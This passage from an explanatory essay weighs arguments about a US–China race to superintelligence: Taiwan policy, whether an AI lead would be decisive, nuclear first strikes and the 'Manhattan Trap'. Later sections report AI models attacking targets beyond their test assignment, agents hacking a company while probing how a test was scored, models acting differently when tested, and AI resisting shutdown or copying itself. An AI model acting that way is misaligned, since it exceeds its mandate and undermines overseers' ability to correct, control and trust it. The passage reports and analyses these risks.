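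Even with an ocean between them, a country that neglected AI would probably become poorer and less influential. The argument concerns survival, so it applies much more to the fear that drives an arms race than to competition for customers.

### Taiwan, the allies and the chip factories

The Pacific protects the American and Chinese homelands, but Taiwan lies just off the Chinese coast. Kavanagh (2026), in *Cross-Strait Crossroads*, expects that in a war over the island the United States would have to project power across thousands of miles of ocean for weeks, through defences that China has built to keep it out. China would face a daunting amphibious landing. Each side would therefore need forces that can attack across water, which are the forces the other side finds most threatening.

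The United States has had this problem before. After it conquered the Philippines, it could not defend them without threatening Japan's home waters, and Japan could not secure those waters without putting the Philippines at risk. Jervis describes how the naval agreements of 1922 eased the problem for a time. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Some American officials, including military officers, thought the country should give up the Philippines.

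Glaser wants the United States to keep defending Japan and South Korea. He thinks it can deter an attack on them much as it deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, by keeping troops in both countries and maintaining some risk of nuclear escalation. China doesn't claim either country as part of its homeland, and Japan is larger than Taiwan and separated from China by more water.

Other American scholars, whom Glaser calls neo-isolationists, take the ocean argument further. They question why the United States, if its homeland is safe anyway, should keep alliances that could draw it into a distant war. Glaser describes their arguments as powerful, but in his work on Taiwan he assumes that the alliances will continue. Supporters say the alliances keep the peace among Asia's major powers and discourage countries such as Japan from building nuclear weapons. Those benefits may be real, but they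 don't follow from the ocean argument, which by itself gives the United States little reason to defend anyone in Asia.

A further difficulty is that Jervis's safe islands were self-sufficient, while the United States depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. Glaser (2025), in *Considering a US-Supported Self-Defense Option for Taiwan*, cites a projection that the United States will produce 20 per cent, and possibly almost 30 per cent, of the most advanced chips by 2032, up from none in 2022. Even then, it would need foreign factories for most of its supply.

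Glaser counts Taiwan's chip factories as an economic interest and concludes that Taiwan is not vital to the United States. That conclusion depends on whether an ocean and nuclear weapons would still protect a country that was behind in AI. If they would, losing Taiwan's chips would be a severe economic blow that the United States could survive. If the leader in AI could overpower everyone else, the factories would be vital to national security, and the case for not fighting over Taiwan would be much weaker.

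### Glaser's bargain

In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?*, Glaser (2015) proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South and East China Seas and accept a long-term American military presence in East Asia.

Giving up territory, or a commitment to protect it, can prevent a war if it satisfies a rival with limited aims. It can also make the rival feel safer and end a military competition over the disputed place. But if the rival wants much more, the concession is dangerous because it may make the rival stronger and bolder. Glaser wanted Chinese concessions in return partly as evidence about China's aims, since a government planning to push the United States out of Asia would be reluctant to accept American bases there. He still considered the choice between the bargain and existing policy a close call.

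By 2025 he was proposing a narrower policy, in which the United States would publicly rule out using its own forces if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, but would continue to arm and train the Taiwanese. Taiwan would adopt a "porcupine" strategy, with large numbers of mobile missiles, mines, small boats and drones that could survive the first Chinese strikes. Because the United States would act without waiting for Chinese concessions, it would not get the evidence about China's aims that the bargain was supposed to provide.

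Glaser acknowledges the military weaknesses. China spends 12 to 25 times as much on defence as Taiwan. In one war game, Taiwan fought alone with the forces it was expected to have in 2026, and China succeeded after more than two months and large losses. In another study, American forces used about 5,000 long-range missiles in three to four weeks. Taiwan can make about 200 anti-ship missiles a year and is buying 400 from the United States, so at that rate it would need more than two decades to reach 5,000. A porcupine strategy would also do little against a blockade.

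The change could make a war between the United States and China more likely. The chance of such a war is the chance that China attacks Taiwan multiplied by the chance that the United States then intervenes. To use invented numbers, if those chances are 10 and 80 per cent under present policy, the risk of war is 8 per cent. If ruling out intervention doubled the chance of an attack to 20 per cent and cut the chance of intervention to 30 per cent, the risk would fall to 6 per cent. But if the chance of intervention fell only to 50 per cent, because Americans watching Taiwan lose might still want to join in, the risk would rise to 10 per cent. Glaser therefore wants the United States to commit firmly to staying out, perhaps by cutting the forces it would need to intervene.

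He also rejects bluffing, in which Washington would keep its ambiguous commitment but secretly plan not to fight. American forces would have to prepare for the war, almost nobody would know the policy was a bluff, and the government might fool itself.

As Glaser admits, very few foreign policy experts in Washington support ending the commitment. Kavanagh also argues for non-intervention, however, and the Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* recommends supporting Taiwan while gradually ruling out direct American involvement. Glaser again called for an end to the commitment in a December 2025 book, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Charles L. Glaser's New Book Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025).

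### Objections to the bargain

Many critics doubt that China would stop at Taiwan. Taipei Times (2011) reported that the naval scholars James Holmes and Toshi Yoshihara objected that governments had often tried to secure peace by giving up land, with "ephemeral results at best". In an exchange with Glaser, Shyu-tu Lee argued that China's aims were essentially unlimited, and Douglas Paal wanted Beijing to move first by changing its military deployments.

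Glaser thinks that China is unlikely to have unlimited aims and has shown little sign of wanting to conquer its neighbours. But even an honest Chinese promise might not last, because a stronger China could later change its mind about American bases. By then the United States could not easily restore Taiwan's independence from Beijing.

Taiwan would also be useful to the Chinese military. According to Pacific Forum's *Trading away Taiwan is no bargain for the USA*, control of the island would extend air cover for the Chinese navy and help its submarines enter the Philippine Sea, where they could threaten American aircraft carriers. Glaser concluded that the gain would not be significant. Although it would matter little to the defence of California, it could matter a good deal to the defence of Japan, which he wants the United States to continue.

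The people of Taiwan have the most to lose from the bargain. A contributor to Taipei Times complained that Glaser had ignored their wishes and the difference between their democracy and China's political system. Glaser's 2015 article did recognise that the bargain could sacrifice an American interest in supporting democracy. Sending weapons reduces that sacrifice, but Taiwan would still be less able to defend itself than if American forces fought beside it.

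American allies might wonder whether they would be next. Glaser would reassure them with more troops and joint exercises, and he doubts that Japan would side with a China it fears. He concedes that this assumes a US government that values its alliances, and that President Trump's policies have created deep concern about those alliances.

It is also unclear whether Beijing would want the deal. Pacific Forum suspected that the idea appealed less there than in Washington. China already regards Taiwan as its own, so it might see little reason to make concessions to get it. Wu (2025), a prominent Chinese scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, called for some kind of bargain in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, but Chinese leaders might still reject Glaser's terms.

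### Mearsheimer's reply

Mearsheimer agrees that water protects great powers, but he expects them to compete fiercely anyway. He argues that a state that dominates its own region has no strong neighbour to fear and is free to interfere in other regions, so it tries to stop any other state from achieving the same position. The United States dominates the Americas, and he predicts that it will try to keep China from dominating Asia, while China will try to push the Americans out.

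Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, an essay in The National Interest, that war is more likely in Asia than it was in Europe during the Cold War. A war in the middle of Europe would probably have gone nuclear, and fear of that made both sides cautious. Leaders can imagine a smaller war around Asia's trouble spots, with less risk of nuclear escalation, so they may be more willing to start one. Nuclear weapons could then protect both homelands without preventing a war over Taiwan. Jervis also thought that violence below the nuclear level would remain a problem, even in the most stable of his four worlds.

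Mearsheimer predicted arms races and export controls modelled on those of the Cold War. The American chip controls fit his prediction, but they also fit Glaser's warning that Americans might exaggerate the Chinese threat and create a rivalry that geography didn't make necessary. The controls alone are therefore not enough to tell which of them is right.

Glaser is a defensive realist, one of those who think that states seeking safety often do better by showing restraint. He answers that dominating Asia would make China only slightly safer, because its size, location and nuclear weapons already make it very hard to attack. The attempt would be risky and might well fail, since Japan and South Korea could respond to an American withdrawal by building larger forces and perhaps nuclear weapons. The American alliance with Japan even benefits China, because it lets Japan spend less on its own military.

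Glaser makes an exception for sea trade. The American navy could blockade China during a war over Taiwan, so China has a reason to want control of nearby waters. He expects the bargain to ease that competition by removing its most likely cause.

The defensive realists' answer works best if China mainly wants to be safe, because reassurance can't do much to settle a dispute over an island that both sides want. Liff and Ikenberry, in *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014), examined military competition in the Asia-Pacific and found some evidence of a security dilemma, but no full-scale arms race. In several cases, real conflicts of interest contributed to the build-up or were its main cause, because at least one side believed that the other wanted to change the status quo.

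China may also want to lead Asia for reasons of status or history. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist whom Glaser cites, thinks it does, but Michael Swaine, another China specialist, found no conclusive evidence that China is committed to replacing American power. Glaser accepts that such ambitions would be incompatible with the American presence in Asia and would make intense competition likely. The ocean would still protect both homelands, but the two militaries would have good reason to match each other's drones and targeting systems around Taiwan and Japan.

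## The argument for winning, and whether a lead would be decisive

People who want the United States to win the race expect the most capable AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder overpower every rival. They think the leader might use AI to get around the ocean and secure nuclear arsenal that would otherwise protect a country that falls behind.

### The case for winning

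Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans. Applied to weapons, that work could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. That would be like an army going from horses and rifles to tanks within a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

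Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. An American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. If superintelligence compresses decades of progress into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks even a few months might be enough if AI advanced very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

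Aschenbrenner also argues that a democratic lead would protect other countries. A dictator with superintelligence could impose his will abroad and rule at home through robot police that never rebel. He doesn't know what the Chinese government intends and admits that it might leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want their freedom to depend on that. He also argues that a lead would give time for safety work. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to check its systems, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. He thinks a treaty would be too easy to break and wants the democracies to use their lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

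President Trump makes a simpler case. In September 2026 he said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no second place, according to МК's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters that the chip was the world's most powerful weapon and that whoever won the race for super intelligence would win, according to ПРАЙМ's *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026). He didn't explain what the winner would gain. His administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so his claim is much broader than Aschenbrenner's.

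The two men also want the lead for different purposes. Aschenbrenner would use part of it to slow down at dangerous moments. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and ruled out joint work with China because the United States was so far ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He and his advisers fear that China would promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States, the White House correspondent Emily Feng said in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026).

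Some of the loudest supporters of winning have money at stake. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives both examples and notes that some people who talk of a race want government contracts or looser rules, while others sincerely believe in it. The think tank SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* urged the incoming administration to set up "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Financial interests are a reason to check the argument for winning carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

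Whether a democratic lead would protect other countries depends on what the leading country did with it. Aschenbrenner thinks that anyone with superintelligence would be tempted to use it to crush opposition, and he relies on the American constitution to prevent that, but foreigners would have no vote on how the United States used it. He also cites nuclear weapons as proof that a leading country can enforce rules, because the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. But the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals, and they negotiated it together.

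The argument for winning rests on four premises: AI can produce a decisive advantage, a small lead will grow because better AI speeds up AI research, the leader can use its advantage before rivals respond, and the leader will keep control of its own system. Aschenbrenner himself has doubts about the last premise, because he thinks American laboratories are so poorly secured that China could steal a finished model. Those who think racing defeats its own purpose have a deeper worry, that the winner might lose control to the AI.

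### Does AI research speed itself up?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution. Despite this increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

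*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) gives other measures of the same kind. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model raised productivity roughly fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

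AI can make coding much faster while speeding up research far less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding four times faster. The project still takes seven weeks, because somebody has to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them.

Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. The economists show that it might not, because each discovery can make the next one harder to find. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if

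return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort, which combines people and computing, both triple every year, so the return to research is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and take the third term to be about 6.5, so a 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

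From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. A 10 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI better at research and so adds almost 6 per cent to research effort, but keeping up the pace takes about 10 per cent more. Companies have to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips, and progress would slow if they stopped.

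This result is fragile, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. One estimate they list, which covers every stage of building a model, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that figure is right and nothing else changes, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Companies don't publish the spending data that would settle the question.

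The economists also think that AI's contribution has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But it might not last. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, training would still cost $50 million, and further progress would depend on the other process.

### Would a small lead grow?

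A lead can grow without self-sustaining acceleration. If the leader's models help its researchers more than the follower's models help theirs, the leader pulls further ahead, even if both would slow down without new chips. The leader may also earn more from its models and spend the money on more compute.

Acceleration can also make a lead more valuable without making it longer. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, and some measure of their AI's ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If ability doubles every three months instead, the leader is four times as capable. The gap of six to seven months that ChinaTalk estimates could therefore matter much more in the future than it does today.

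But the follower's AI speeds up its research too. The follower can read published work, learn from products on the market and, if Aschenbrenner is right that the labs' security is weak, steal the rest. Chips are harder to copy, which may be the best reason to expect an American lead to last. If research needs many experiments, a country short of chips can't make up for that with clever models alone.

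Better AI research also doesn't automatically produce better weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Faster progress might be confined to tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as coding and parts of mathematics. Hacking is partly such a task. But a new missile or submarine sensor needs materials, factories and physical trials, and a trial at sea takes about as long however intelligent the sensor's designer is.

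Aschenbrenner replies that robots will do the physical work. He expects robot factories to multiply and economic growth to reach tens of per cent a year. As a hypothetical example, if two economies start equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 5, the first will be almost three times as large after five years and more than eight times as large after ten. That gap could be decisive in a long conventional war, but it takes years to develop, and the country behind can build robots too.

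The Gulf War is not a very good guide to a contest between the United States and China. In 1991 the coalition already had large numbers of weapons and crews trained to use them, whereas a country that reached superintelligence first would initially have mostly designs. The coalition also spent months assembling its army in Saudi Arabia, which borders Iraq, while an ocean separates the United States from China. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A similar technological lead might well decide a battle around Taiwan, but that wouldn't show that either country could safely defeat the other at home.

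### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. James Fearon disagrees, arguing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND that AGI would give a country neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence. He adds that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a rival.

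A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.6 per cent. That chance rises to 37 per cent if the odds per launcher are 99 per cent, and to about 90 per cent if they are 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that the launchers' chances of survival are independent, so a single flaw that disabled all of them at once would be far more dangerous. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studies the main ways AI might threaten a nuclear deterrent: finding submarines, tracking mobile missiles, disabling command systems and shooting down whatever survives.

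**Submarines.** Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so a satellite can't photograph a submarine deep below the surface. Hunters mainly listen for it, but a modern submarine can be almost as quiet as the sea. A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance is only an eighth as strong at twice the distance. AI could pick out faint patterns in data from thousands of sensors and direct fleets of underwater drones. It can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor, so an attacker would still need sensors across vast areas of ocean, with power and a way to report back through the water. The attacker would then have to follow every submarine on patrol until it could attack all of them at once.

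This protects the United States better than China, whose submarines are generally thought to be noisier. China can keep them near its own coast, where its navy and aircraft can defend them, but it relies more heavily on land-based missiles.

A missile launcher on a truck can hide in a tunnel or among ordinary traffic, and it can move after a satellite has seen it. If an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the truck drives at 50 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was when the missile was fired, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroyed every truck within five kilometres, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover that area and be sure of destroying a single launcher.

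Continuous tracking would make this much easier. AI can already search satellite images faster than human analysts, and a large network of radar satellites could watch through cloud and at night. AI may help more with this task than with the other three. The defender can respond with decoys, tunnels and unpredictable movements, many of them cheaper than satellites. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that coalition aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher, even though the coalition controlled the skies over Iraq.

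An attacker might target the command systems that send the order to fire, rather than the missiles themselves. A single flaw in those systems could disable every launcher at once, and AI that is good at finding software weaknesses could help an attacker exploit one. But governments can keep nuclear command networks off the internet and build several independent ways to send an order. Malicious software would then have to reach isolated and unfamiliar equipment, stay hidden, and work everywhere at the same moment.

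Cutting the links might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if an attack destroys the government. Other countries could give commanders similar authority, but that would raise the risk of a launch by mistake.

**Missile defence.** An intercontinental missile is easiest to see while its engines burn, but they burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by. China could launch from deep inland, out of reach of interceptors at sea. Most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. Once a warhead is coasting through space, lightweight decoys follow the same path because there is no air to slow them down. In the last minute or so, the air slows the decoys more than the warhead and so separates them, but that leaves the defender time to protect only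 a small area.

AI could help tell warheads from decoys and decide which interceptor should go where, but it couldn't make an interceptor reach a target that was too far away. Cheap production might solve that problem by putting interceptors almost everywhere, which is why Aschenbrenner's robot factories matter to his argument. He also points to an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent would be three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

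An attacker would probably combine all these methods, which is more worrying than any one of them alone. If a first strike left five of the 100 missiles, each with four warheads, defences would face 20 warheads. If they had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 12 per cent. A leader willing to lose two cities might still attack, but few plausible gains would be worth that.

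Fearon thinks the obstacles are insurmountable because nobody could rehearse such an attack against the real enemy, the task is complex, and the defender could respond in many ways. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence might discover a new method, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. No one can rule this out, but without knowing the method, no one can say how long it would take to build or how a rival might defeat it.

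### What can cross an ocean without an army

If the United States or China had an AI that could break into power stations, banks and military networks, it could hurt the other country without sending soldiers, and it could copy the AI thousands of times. The Pacific is no protection against this kind of attack, because computer code crosses it in a fraction of a second.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran simulated network attacks with a version that lacked OpenAI's cyber safeguards. In 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust) against targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain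 attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

These results show that a model can complete a complicated attack without a human choosing each step, and that success rates can rise steeply from one model to the next. They also show a model exceeding the limits of its task, which should worry any government that plans to use one as a weapon. But a simulated network contains only what its builders put into it. A real country has thousands of different networks, with staff who may notice an intruder, cut connections and change passwords. The attacker has to find the important machines without a map and reach equipment that may have no outside connection. A success rate of 29.2 per cent on a simulated target therefore doesn't mean a 29.2 per cent chance of crippling a government.

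Hackers who break into a system also may not cause lasting damage. In December 2015 hackers cut electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. A much larger attack could kill people and cause enormous losses, especially if it destroyed equipment that takes months to replace. But a country without electricity could still have submarines at sea, and its leaders might treat the attack as the start of a war.

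Cyberattack is nevertheless the form of power in which a short lead could matter most, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. If the leader's model found serious flaws that nobody in the other country could find, the leader could exploit them the same day. The rival could protect itself by finding the flaws first with its own models or by repairing them quickly after the first attack, but if it were six months behind, it might not manage either in time. Attacking would still be a gamble, because using a secret flaw reveals it, and the damage might not be enough to prevent retaliation.

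Disease can also cross an ocean, and Aschenbrenner suggests that an AI-designed pathogen might target particular ethnic groups, or that an attacker might keep the cure for itself. An epidemic would be slow and hard to confine to one country, so it is a poor way to disarm an enemy whose missile crews can fire within minutes. Fearon worries more about small groups and individuals using such weapons, because they may have no territory to threaten in return. He also fears that AI could help people turn a society against itself through mass subversion. Disease and subversion could both badly weaken a great power, but neither danger depends on one country reaching AGI well ahead of the other.

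### How large and how long a lead would have to be

How large a lead a country needs depends on what it wants to do. Winning a battle near Taiwan might take only better targeting and large numbers of better drones for as long as the fighting lasted. Spying on the rival or disrupting its networks might take a lead of months. To overpower a nuclear-armed rival on its own territory, a country would need a disarming strike that was almost certain to succeed, or defences that could stop nearly all the weapons that survived one.

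A country would need time to turn an AI lead into that ability. Suppose it took four years to design, build and install enough sensors, drones and interceptors, and the rival noticed the work after one year. If the rival could add decoys, launchers and new ways to send orders within two years, it would be ready before the attacker. A seven-month lead in AI would make little difference. If AI cut the four years to six months and the rival still needed two years, the attacker would be ready first.

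The numbers are invented, but they show that the lead has to outlast both the time the rival needs to respond and the time it needs to catch up. A gap of six or seven months between models is probably far too short for a disarming strike, because most of the obstacles are in oceans, tunnels and factories. A safer estimate is a lead of several years, with an advantage in production as well as software, and even that might not be enough against a rival that kept changing its forces. Aschenbrenner similarly estimates that complete dominance would require a lead of a couple of years, though he thinks months could be enough if AI improved explosively.

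Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will improve that fast and whether its progress will reach the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to measure the speed of improvement, and AI companies could publish the missing data. The effect on the physical world is harder to test before it happens. Fearon expects physical limits and cheap countermeasures to protect a careful nuclear power, while Aschenbrenner expects a billion superintelligent scientists to get past limits that look firm today. What engineers now know about submarines and missiles supports Fearon's view more, but his view applies to a country that keeps its forces well hidden and maintained. China is therefore less protected than the United States as long as its submarines are noisier and its arsenal is smaller.

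Leaders may act before the experts agree. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do.

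## The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that give the United States and China a reason to race to superintelligence would, if true, also make the race so dangerous that both should prefer to avoid it. The paper accepts two of these assumptions for the sake of argument: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, letting the first country to build it overpower every rival, and governments know this and care most about their own survival.

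The argument assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. This is a strong assumption, because the advantage would have to come suddenly and overcome nuclear deterrence. If AI improved gradually, a rival could keep up by building or stealing similar systems, or could intervene before the leader got far ahead. People who doubt that AI would give such an advantage, as Fearon does, have less reason to fear the race and less reason to join it. But the argument doesn't apply to a government that expects a large but not decisive benefit from being first and thinks the dangers are small.

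### War before anyone has won

A state that expects to be defeated if its rival's project succeeds has a reason to stop the project early. Katzke and Futerman think China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike. The attack would have to come before the project was finished, because a truly decisive superintelligence could not be deterred.

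The argument covers three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be visible in its electricity use, construction, supply chains and recruitment. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race, but that implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

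Better security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the lead disappears. If they can't, the rival loses its easiest way of keeping up and has more reason to use force. Moving the whole project to a few guarded sites makes theft harder, but it also lets an attacker destroy more with a single strike.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, since players lose nothing real by attacking. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that real leaders would attack. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, doubt that an attack would end the rival's programme, and hesitate to fight a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and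 colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

A race could also lead to war even if neither country decided to stop the other. If one had secretly broken into the other's military networks, both might enter a crisis expecting to win.

### Losing control of the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind racing are true, losing control of a superintelligence would be both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. It would be worse because a system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would be more likely because a decisive lead requires AI to improve very fast. Engineers would have little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a far more capable system. Competition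 would also draw money and researchers away from safety.

Anyone who believes in a decisive advantage will find the point about severity hard to reject. The point about likelihood depends on AI improving explosively, which is uncertain, but so does most of the case for a decisive lead.

Rendall and colleagues explain how control could fail. Much of today's training rewards a system for what it does, but the trainers mostly can't tell why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently. Rendall and colleagues also say that current systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. They cite investigations of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. METR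 concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared it to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. People also couldn't count on switching it off, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, and it could copy itself elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues see a possible security dilemma between people and machines. People might want to shut an AI down before it became too powerful, and the AI might expect this. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

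### Power at home

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could be dangerous to the country that built it. The few people in charge, perhaps the heads of a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think the system would need to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, but designing such a system takes time and public debate, which a secret race doesn't allow. They aim this argument at Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to win in order to protect democracy.

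The threat to democracy is a weaker reason for a government to hold back than the other two. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival, and the United States would still survive as a state if it lost its democracy. A president who expected to control the AI system might welcome the extra power. The argument should have more effect on voters and legislators, who would lose power.

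Rendall and colleagues give a different list of dangers: defeat by the rival, a war that might turn nuclear, and a race that AI itself wins. They include defeat because at most one country can come first, and it might not be the United States. They raise the danger of an American dictator separately, as an objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. Their argument also relies less on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, because even a groundless fear of a first strike could start a nuclear war.

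In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster, but Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the rivalry more stable.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A government can accept that a race is dangerous and still join it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Such a government will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same government would do better to wait.

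Many people who think a race is inevitable regard it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A promise to stay silent doesn't help, because each suspect would gain by breaking it.

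In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and a rabbit otherwise. Hunting the stag together is stable because neither gains by leaving, but hunting rabbits separately is stable too. To cooperate, each hunter needs enough confidence that the other will turn up, and neither needs to punish the other. The invented states A and B were in a stag hunt, because they preferred mutual restraint but armed when they distrusted each other.

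Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which game two equal countries are playing. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and acceleration by either one costs both of them *c* in added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of still coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

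(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone then expects to gain 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If the loss from the danger is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 4, they are in a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0, so a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. They conclude that even imperfect checks on an agreement could be enough. But they assume racing alone is worth only a fifth as much as joint restraint, and much of the argument for trying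 to win the race is about whether that is true.

### A worked example

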